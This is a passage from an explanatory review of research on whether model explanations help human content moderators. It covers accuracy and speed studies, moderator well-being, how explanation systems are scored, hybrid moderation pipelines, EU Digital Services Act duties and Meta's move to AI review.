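The gain from the researchers' explanations is also hard to interpret, because all of them pointed to the right verdict. Naming a target and a stereotype implies that a post is toxic, and "no target" implies that it isn't. The study had no group that saw the same verdicts without the reasons. Participants didn't always follow the explanations, and were right on just 64.1% of the subtly toxic posts even when the researchers counted only whether they judged a post toxic or not. The experiment is best read as showing how much reliable advice could help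 with hard posts, rather than whether the wording of the explanations helped.

Each of the three kinds of help added about 4 seconds per post, which reduces the number of posts a person can review in an hour from about 340 (at 10.6 seconds each) to about 240 (at 14.9 seconds). Most of the delay doesn't come from reading, because naming the targeted group takes only a word or two and slowed people down almost as much. The researchers consider the delay a sign of more careful thought and suggest showing explanations only for difficult posts. The platform would then need to know in advance which posts are difficult. In the experiment, the researchers had chosen the posts so that two thirds were difficult.

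### Professional moderators

In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) studied whether explanations made 25 moderators from Snapchat faster. They recruited moderators rather than crowdworkers, who have little experience of applying a platform's policy. They also mention evidence that lay people often change their minds about whether a post is toxic, even without new information.

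Each moderator judged 2,400 English posts in three blocks of 800. In one block, moderators saw only the post. In another, they also saw the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, in general wording. In the remaining block, coloured tags marked the parts of the post that broke the rule. In "immigrants are parasites", for instance, one tag would mark "immigrants" as the target and a protected group, and another would mark "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison. The interface told moderators that every post had been reported as potentially harmful, including those shown without an explanation. The order of the blocks and the posts in each varied between moderators.

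Moderators took 18.14 seconds per post on average. The general policy text made no difference (an estimated change of 0.02 seconds), while the tags saved 1.34 seconds, or 7.4%, which is 18 minutes over 800 posts (about four hours of work). The balanced explanations that GPT-3 wrote for Wang and colleagues would be of little use at this pace, because they are 173 words long and would take most people around 40 seconds to read.

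Nine of the 25 moderators were significantly faster with tags, 13 showed no significant change and three were slower. All three slower moderators had seen the tagged posts first. Calabrese and colleagues suspect that the posts were unlike the ones moderators usually see, and that everyone needed time to get used to them, whether or not their first posts had tags. The order was balanced, so this shouldn't have created the average speedup. The estimate of that speedup is probably less precise than reported, because the statistical model allowed for some moderators being faster than others but not for tags helping some more than others.

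Neither kind of explanation significantly changed moderators' accuracy. The study could have missed some changes because it scored these professionals against crowdworkers' labels, whereas a platform would normally treat the professionals' decisions as correct. Without explanations, individual moderators matched the crowdworkers' labels between 73% and 92% of the time.

The tags also came from human annotators of an existing dataset, not from a model, and the researchers added some errors by hand. One post in ten was harmless but had tags that made it look like a violation, and another one in ten broke the policy but had the wrong parts tagged. Accuracy on these two groups did not change significantly either, which is somewhat reassuring. But 80% of the explanations were correct, while the best model available at the time scored only 53% on a measure of how well it reproduced the human tags.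 The researchers chose not to use that model because they wanted to know how useful correct explanations are. The 7.4% is therefore closer to an upper limit for this kind of explanation than to what a platform could have expected in 2024.

In a survey afterwards, 84% of the moderators preferred the tags. Sixty percent said they had used the tags consistently, compared with 8% for the policy text, which most consulted only when in doubt. In this study, the moderators' preference matched the measured effect. Some moderators complained about incorrect tags, and some said they still had to read the whole post to understand its context.

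### Discomfort and unequal effects

Moderators read hateful posts all day, and some belong to the groups the posts attack. Nguyen and colleagues measured how explanations affect people in this position. Their participants, about half of them Asian, judged tweets that a classifier had flagged as anti-Asian hate. Half of the flags were wrong. One group saw no explanation, one saw words highlighted by LIME, and one saw counterfactuals, which were edited versions of the tweets that the classifier would not have flagged.

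Participants rated six negative feelings, such as sadness and anger, from 1 to 5 before and after the task. The total rose by 3.4 points without explanations and by 1.7 with highlights. The researchers suggest that highlights let people look at a few words without taking in the whole sentence. If so, highlights may also lead people to underestimate toxicity. Carton and colleagues' participants did so more often, which they attribute to participants reading only the highlighted words.

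Counterfactuals raised negative feelings by 4.1 points among Asian participants and by 1.7 among the others. Yet the Asian participants were faster, taking about 21 seconds per tweet compared with 29. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a platform that wants to save time could therefore have a reason to assign hateful posts to the people those posts hurt most. They suggest that regulators could fine platforms for doing so, or that platforms could send such posts to moderators from other groups.

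Compared with people who saw no explanations, people who saw counterfactuals also came to agree slightly more with three statements meant to capture anti-Asian bias. This may be because some of the edited tweets were still hateful even though the classifier had passed them. But the statements measure prejudice only roughly. One was that the Chinese Communist Party and its leader should apologise to the world, which a person might believe without hostility towards Asian people.

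All of these findings need confirmation. The researchers compared five outcomes across three conditions and two groups and reported mainly the significant differences, most of which only narrowly reached significance. With that many comparisons, chance would produce one or two significant differences. The researchers also wrote the counterfactuals themselves because the software-generated ones were too poor to use. They report that people were more accurate with highlights than with counterfactuals, but the averages they give are too close together to fit their own significance test. Participants saw only a dozen tweets in one sitting, which is little evidence about the effect of doing this work for years.

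*HateBuffer* (2025) addresses moderators' well-being more directly by rewriting hateful text before they read it. Earlier studies had found that blurring or greying out images makes moderation less distressing without reducing accuracy. Text needs a different method because its meaning causes the harm. Participants played moderators at a fictional news platform, and the researchers examined how they felt and how well they moderated.

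### How new systems are scored

Recent papers on explaining hate speech often cite the Snapchat study as evidence that moderators benefit from explanations. Several of these papers evaluate their own explanations without asking anyone to use them for moderation.

Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ExPO-HM*, trained a model to explain a meme before deciding whether it is hateful. The training rewards the model for correct decisions and for being confident in them after writing its explanation. An AI judge scored how closely the explanations matched human-written reasons for the same memes. The new model scored 6.2 out of 10, compared with 5.2 for the same base model after more standard training. Crowdworkers also rated how well the explanations helped them understand why a meme was hateful or harmless, and the average rose from 1.6 to 2.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. The researchers take the agreement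 between the two scores as support for the AI judge. Both scores measure how plausible the explanations are, but neither measures whether they would help a moderator decide better or faster.

Plausible explanations may sway AI judges as well as human ones. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) changed only the explanation and kept the image, question and answer the same. Ordinary plausible explanations shifted the AI judges' verdicts about as much as deliberate attempts at persuasion did. Replacing human raters with a model makes scoring cheaper, but it doesn't solve this problem.

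In *Explain the Flag* (Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues, 2026), 18 people who work with organisations concerned with hate speech and online safety rated English, French and Greek explanations from a system that combines a language model with a dictionary of derogatory terms. With Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the language model, the explanations averaged 4.24 out of 5 for content in English but 3.35 in Greek, where the system wrongly flagged more posts. The researchers attribute much of the gap to explanations of wrong flags, which got lower marks for content even when they were well written. This is encouraging, because it means informed raters can see through some fluent but mistaken reasons. But these raters had also worked on labelling the posts and had time to think about them, and the study didn't test whether a busy moderator would notice the same flaws.

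Hu and Lee (2026), in *HateXScore*, try to get away from overlap with human rationales. Their score is the average of four checks:

- The explanation states a verdict.
- The words it quotes affect the model's output, which the researchers test by masking them.
- It names a protected group.
- The verdict, the quoted words and the group are consistent with one another.

The masking check works like the deletion tests described earlier, so the score measures both faithfulness and plausibility. The scoring is lenient in one respect, because an explanation earns a quarter of the points just for stating a verdict, which the models almost always did on the English datasets.

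To validate the score, three experts in hate speech moderation examined 600 explanations by GPT-4o. They agreed with the automatic checks of quotations and target groups about as well as they agreed with one another. When GPT-4o's verdict contradicted the dataset's label, the experts sided with GPT-4o 74.8% of the time if its explanation scored above 0.5, and with the label 77.3% of the time otherwise. Hu and Lee conclude that a high score can help identify mislabeled posts.

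However, the experts could see the model's explanation when they judged the post. GPT-3's reasons pushed people's ratings towards whichever verdict they supported, so the explanations that scored highest may just have been the most convincing. Asking the experts for their verdict before showing them the explanation would have shown whether this was the case.

### What could explain the conflicting results

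| Study | Participants | Explanations | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carton and colleagues | 480 crowdworkers | Words highlighted by a model | No clear change | Faster than with the prediction alone, but no faster than without help |
| Wang and colleagues | 2,400 crowdworkers | GPT-3's arguments for either verdict | Not directly measured, but ratings moved towards the argument | Not reported |
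| *BiasX* | 454 crowdworkers | Implied stereotypes, written by researchers or GPT-3.5 | Better with the researchers' explanations only | About 4 seconds slower |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 283 crowdworkers | LIME highlights or handwritten counterfactuals | Unclear | Non-Asian participants slower than Asian ones with counterfactuals |
| Calabrese and colleagues | 25 professional moderators | Tags made by people, or policy text | No significant change | 1.34 seconds faster with tags, no change with policy text |

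Much of the difference in accuracy probably comes from who wrote the explanations. In *BiasX*, researchers wrote them knowing the right answer, so the explanations gave participants information that a model working from the post alone may not have had. The highlights in the Wikipedia study came from a model that was usually wrong. They also couldn't show how many other people would find the comment toxic, which was what participants most needed to know.

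That doesn't explain why the Snapchat moderators, who mostly saw correct tags made by people, became no more accurate. The moderators knew their policy well, and the researchers had not selected for difficult posts, so the moderators may have had little room to improve. Crowdworkers who judged subtly toxic posts without help were right less than half the time. Also, a fifth of the explanations at Snapchat were wrong, while the most helpful ones in *BiasX* were all correct. The two studies differ in so many ways that their results don't really contradict each other.

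How long people take to judge a post may depend on whether the explanation shows them where to look. Tags and highlights mark words that a moderator has to read anyway, and she can check them quickly. A bare prediction or the name of a targeted group makes a claim about the post without pointing to the evidence, and crowdworkers slowed down when shown either one. The general policy text at Snapchat also pointed to no evidence, but it did not slow moderators down, perhaps because most consulted it only when they were unsure. This account fits all the timing results in the table except those for counterfactuals, which differed between groups of readers. But nobody has tested it by presenting the same information both as marks on the text and as a separate claim.

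These studies also don't include the experiment a platform would most need, which would give professional moderators tags or reasons from a current model, including its real mistakes, and compare them with human-made ones on the same posts. If most of the 7.4% time saving disappeared with the model's tags, the platform would need better explanations. Even if the saving remained, the platform would have to check whether moderators were working faster by accepting more of the model's wrong flags.

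## How study results are used to divide moderation between models and people

On large platforms, models settle many moderation cases without human involvement. The platform therefore has to decide which posts moderators review, as well as what to show them beside each post.

### A hybrid pipeline

A typical division of the work looks like this:

1. A classifier scores each post for how likely it is to break the rules.
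2. The platform automatically removes posts that score above a high threshold and leaves up those below a low one.
3. Moderators review the posts in between, usually with the classifier's label and sometimes with an explanation.
4. If a post comes down, the platform tells its author why.
5. The author can appeal, which leads to a second decision.
6. Developers check samples of the automatic decisions, because otherwise wrong removals would come to light only when authors appealed.

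Where the thresholds should lie depends on how well people do with the posts they get. Suppose the score is the true probability $p$ that a post breaks the rules. Let $W$ be the harm of a wrong removal, $M$ the harm of leaving a violation up, and $c$ the cost of a review, including both the moderator's time and the mistakes she still makes. Automatic removal has an expected cost of $(1-p)W$, and leaving the post up has an expected cost of $pM$. Review is the cheapest option when both exceed $c$, which is the case when

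$$\frac{c}{M} < p < 1 - \frac{c}{W}$$

If $W$ is 1, $M$ is 2 and $c$ is 0.05, people should review posts with a probability between 2.5% and 95%. Even if $c$ were proportional to review time, the 7.4% of that time that coloured tags saved Snapchat's moderators would widen the range only slightly, to between 2.3% and 95.4%. A useful explanation lowers $c$, which justifies sending people more posts if there are enough moderators to read them. An explanation that makes moderators accept more wrong flags raises $c$ and has the opposite effect. The formula treats $c$ as constant, although moderators probably make more mistakes on doubtful posts.

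Scores are also often poor estimates of probability. If a platform that bans only hate speech had automatically removed the highest-scoring tweets in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, more than a third of the removals would have been mistakes, because many of the tweets were offensive but not hate speech.

Explanations can appear at several points in this pipeline:

| Stage | Who sees the explanation | What it is for |
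|---|---|---|
| Review of uncertain posts | Moderator | Deciding whether the flag is right |
| Notice of removal | Author of the post | Understanding the decision and choosing whether to appeal |
| Appeal | Second reviewer | Finding what the first decision got wrong |
| Checks on automatic decisions | Developer or auditor | Finding patterns of error |

Persuasive explanations are probably most harmful at the appeal stage. Users presumably appeal more often when they have a good case, so appealed removals are wrong more often than removals in general. A reviewer who first reads a fluent argument for the removal may be less likely to notice a mistake, so reviewers should form their own view before reading the model's reasons.

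### Two meanings of a correct decision

To set thresholds or compare explanations, a platform needs to know which decisions were right. A decision can be right because it follows the platform's written policy, or because most people would agree with it. These standards conflict when, for instance, a policy bans a slur in every context but most readers see a particular use as a friendly joke.

The choice can reverse a study's result. Suppose a moderator judges 100 posts, and the policy and the majority disagree about 15 of them. On the other 85, she is right 77 times. On the disputed 15, she sides with the policy 6 times without an explanation and 12 times with one that quotes the relevant rule:

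| Standard | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | 77 + 6 = 83 | 77 + 12 = 89 |
| Majority opinion | 77 + 9 = 86 | 77 + 3 = 80 |

The same change in behaviour counts as a gain of 6 points or a loss of 6.

Majority labels are cheaper because crowdworkers can provide them without being trained in a policy, and they suit studies of what users find offensive. A platform that wants its moderators to apply its rules consistently needs rulings from people who know those rules. The Snapchat experiment mixed the two approaches by scoring professional moderators against crowdworkers' labels.

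### Rules for when to trust the model

A single threshold treats all posts alike, even if a model is reliable on some kinds of post and unreliable on others. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people could identify the reliable kinds in advance. In conditional delegation, a person writes rules for when to trust the model, and the model acts alone on the posts those rules cover. Nobody has to judge those posts individually, which makes the approach attractive when there are far more comments than moderators could read.

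The rules were keywords. Moderators on the discussion site Reddit already use a tool called AutoModerator to report or delete every comment that contains a chosen word. Under conditional delegation, the system reports a comment only if it contains the word and the model also predicts that it is toxic. For a set of rules $R$, the precision of the reports, meaning the share that are really toxic, is

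$$\text{precision} = \frac{\#\{\text{toxic, predicted toxic, contains a word in } R\}}{\#\{\text{predicted toxic, contains a word in } R\}}$$

For hand-written rules, the condition "predicted toxic" drops out of both lines.

The researchers trained a BERT-based model on 70,000 comments by Wikipedia editors. They recruited 240 crowdworkers. Half wrote rules for other Wikipedia comments, and half wrote rules for Reddit comments, which were unlike the training data. Participants could search for a word and read the comments that contained it. They had to submit at least ten rules and earned a bonus that rose with every toxic comment reported and fell with every harmless comment reported.

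On each site, one group wrote ordinary keyword rules without seeing the model. The second group saw the model's predictions, the third also saw highlights on the words behind each prediction, and the fourth saw all of this plus a list of the 15 words the model relied on most often.

On both sites, the model's reports were more precise with people's rules than without them. On Wikipedia, conditional delegation also outperformed the hand-written rules. It worked even with words as ordinary as "you", because the model could usually distinguish an attack on someone from a harmless remark addressed to them, which no keyword rule can do.

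Explanations did not improve the rules on either site, although people who saw the list of 15 words wrote more rules per minute than those who saw only predictions. On Reddit, the combined rules of people who saw the list were significantly less precise than hand-written rules, and also less precise than the combined rules of people who saw only predictions. Without the list, conditional delegation on Reddit was neither better nor clearly worse than hand-written rules.

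Part of the problem seems to be that the list showed which words the model relied on, not where the model was right. Only six of its 15 words marked comments on which the model was more precise than usual. One of the other nine was a common swear word that Reddit users often write without hostility. More than half of the participants who saw any output from the model made that word a rule, but it was not among the ten most popular rules in the group that worked without the model.

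The model also helped little where a keyword was already reliable. For example, if 200 comments contain a certain slur and 180 of them are toxic, reporting them all is 90% precise. If the model flags only 150 of the 200, and 138 of those are toxic, precision rises to 92%, but 42 toxic comments go unreported. On Reddit, two slurs were so reliable and common that reporting every comment with either word earned a higher bonus than leaving those comments to the model.

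Lai and colleagues point out that the sites differ in other ways besides their distance from the training data. For example, crowdworkers may know the language of Reddit better than that of Wikipedia's editors. The participants were amateurs who wrote about ten rules in roughly ten minutes. The study also did not count toxic comments that no rule covered, because it assumed moderators are too busy to look for them.

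The model is now outdated, but people could just as easily make the same mistake with a newer model's list. A global explanation can help people decide where to look, but they still have to check whether the model is right there. Participants had no correct labels to check against, whereas platforms usually have records of past decisions. With a few hundred of these for each keyword, a platform could measure the model's precision directly instead of asking people to guess it from explanations. The researchers had learned how much precision matters when they tried a version of the model on a Reddit community and the moderators asked them to shut it down because of its false alarms.

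### Pointing out what an earlier judgement missed

Explanations usually give reasons for a judgement that already exists. *COMPLLLM*, by Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), instead trains a language model to point out what that judgement overlooked. The team includes Hullman and the lead author of the decision-theoretic framework described earlier, and the training uses the same idea of the value of information. If $Z$ is the existing judgement and $S$ the set of points that the model raises, the aim is to maximise

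$$R_{Z,S} - R_Z$$

which is how much an ideal decision-maker would gain from $S$ if she already knew $Z$.

The researchers first have a language model list features of the texts, such as "promotes or condones violence", and mark which texts have each one. A statistical model then estimates how these features and the existing judgement together predict the right answer. For each text, the researchers select the smallest set of features that would most improve on the existing judgement, or none if no feature would help. They train the language model to reproduce these selections, then refine it by rewarding only useful features that occur in the text.

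The moderation test of the method used conversations in which people had tried to provoke bad replies from a chatbot. The existing judgement came from the largest demographic group of annotators in the data, Asian millennial women with a college degree or higher. The majority label across all annotators counted as the correct answer.

In a preregistered experiment, 232 Americans each judged whether the chatbot's last reply was toxic in 28 conversations. They always saw the group's judgement. Each person judged seven conversations with each kind of help:

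| Additional help | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 46.0–53.9% |
| Features chosen without regard to the existing judgement | 48.0% | 44.0–51.9% |
| A stronger model's prediction, with no reason | 48.2% | 43.8–52.3% |
| ComplLLM's features, with a quotation and a one-sentence explanation | 60.9% | 56.7–65.1% |

The comparison with the bare prediction is useful because *BiasX* had no group that saw only a prediction. In this study, the prediction alone didn't help, but it came from a different model and may not always have matched the verdict implied by a feature like "promotes violence".

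The accuracy figures are puzzling, however. Across the dataset, the group's judgement matched the majority's label 84.7% of the time. If the conversations in the experiment were typical, a participant who always copied the judgement would have been right about 85% of the time, far more often than participants were with any kind of help. People without additional help did no better than chance. The paper doesn't explain why. The experiment may have used unusually hard conversations, or participants may have distrusted the judgement and relied on their own.

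The researchers also estimate that ComplLLM's features would raise an ideal decision-maker's accuracy from 84.7% to only 87.8%. On typical conversations, most of the participants' 11-point gain would therefore have come from something other than information the annotators had missed. Perhaps the quotations made people read the reply more carefully. The result is good evidence that the hints helped participants predict the majority's label, but weaker evidence that the hints helped because they were complementary.

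Using the majority's label as the correct answer also affects what the model learns to flag as an oversight. Training counted the women in the group as wrong whenever they disagreed with the majority. If they recognised an insult that most other annotators didn't, ComplLLM would learn to steer a moderator away from their view. A platform could avoid this by training the same method on rulings under its written policy, and could then use it to help a second reviewer with appeals.

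### Reasons the law requires

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, platforms owe users an explanation whether or not it improves anyone's decisions. The English text from the Council of the European Union requires hosting services to give a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when they restrict content or an account because they consider the content illegal or against their terms. This covers demoting a post or stopping payments for it as well as removing it. The statement must include at least:

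- the restriction, how long it lasts and, where relevant, where it applies;
- the facts and circumstances behind the decision, including, where relevant, whether someone had reported the content;
- any use of automation to detect the content or make the decision;
- the law or the term of service in question, and why the content breaks it;
- how to challenge the decision.

The statement must also be specific enough for the user to challenge the decision effectively. There are exceptions, such as for deceptive commercial content posted in bulk. Platforms send their statements, without personal data, to a public database.

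Except for small companies, platforms must give users at least six months to complain free of charge, and must explain their decision on each complaint. Appropriately qualified staff must supervise these decisions, and platforms may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means". Users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, although its decision isn't binding.

These duties appear to be unchanged since 2022. The consolidated German version of the Act, *Verordnung (EU) 2022/2065 des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates* (European Union, 2022), lists no amendments and two corrections, the later from November 2025. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), the European Commission's Digital Omnibus is a package of changes to other digital laws and doesn't target the Act.

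The law requires a statement of reasons to identify the written rule that a post broke. A classifier trained on majority opinion can't supply that statement by itself, because "most people would find this toxic" doesn't identify a rule.

An explanation that is good for a moderator can be a bad statement of reasons for the post's author. For example, a classifier might flag the post that called immigrants "filthy parasites" only because it contains the word "immigrants". Highlighting that word is useful to the moderator because she can see that the flag has a poor basis. If she reads the post and removes it anyway because it compares people to vermin, which the policy forbids, the author should receive her reason, since it led to the removal.

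If the classifier removes the post automatically, there is no moderator's reason to pass on. The Act requires the facts "relied on in taking the decision", and this classifier relied on one word. A language model could write a convincing paragraph about dehumanising comparisons, and the post's author might well accept it, but it would not describe what the classifier relied on. How much a platform must disclose about a model's workings is a question for lawyers and courts, since the Act requires information on the use of automation but doesn't mention feature attributions or anything similar. At the very least, the platform should not present a justification written afterwards as a record of why the post came down.

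### What platforms have published

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is quickly automating its content moderation. In March 2026, it announced that it would deploy more advanced AI to enforce its rules over the next few years (Meta, 2026). Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the company was testing tools built on large language models and would soon use fewer outside moderators. By June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026).

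According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, the company compares a system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deployment, and uses the system only if it consistently does better than current methods. This test is closer to the policy standard of correctness than to the majority standard. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, quotes a company statement that the new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people when acting against violating content, and find 10% more violations. If people were wrong in 10% of such decisions, the systems would be wrong in 8.7%. But employees told the Guardian that the AI often misses nuance, particularly outside English, and wrongly removes posts.

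Both accounts could be true, because an average can improve while results for some languages or kinds of post get worse. Neither shows how well moderators do with the AI's help, which a platform needs to know to set the range of posts that people review.

Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that users who appeal a wrongful ban often end up dealing with more AI. In the EU, a platform may use AI to process a complaint, but qualified staff must supervise the decision.

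No platform, including Meta, appears to have published a study of how moderators' decisions change when they see a current model's reasons in their daily work. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, may provide some outside evidence. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced research that will draw on early, confidential access to Meta's new system. The Board has named better explanations as a possible benefit for users and is asking for views on which cases should go to human reviewers. It has not yet published its report.
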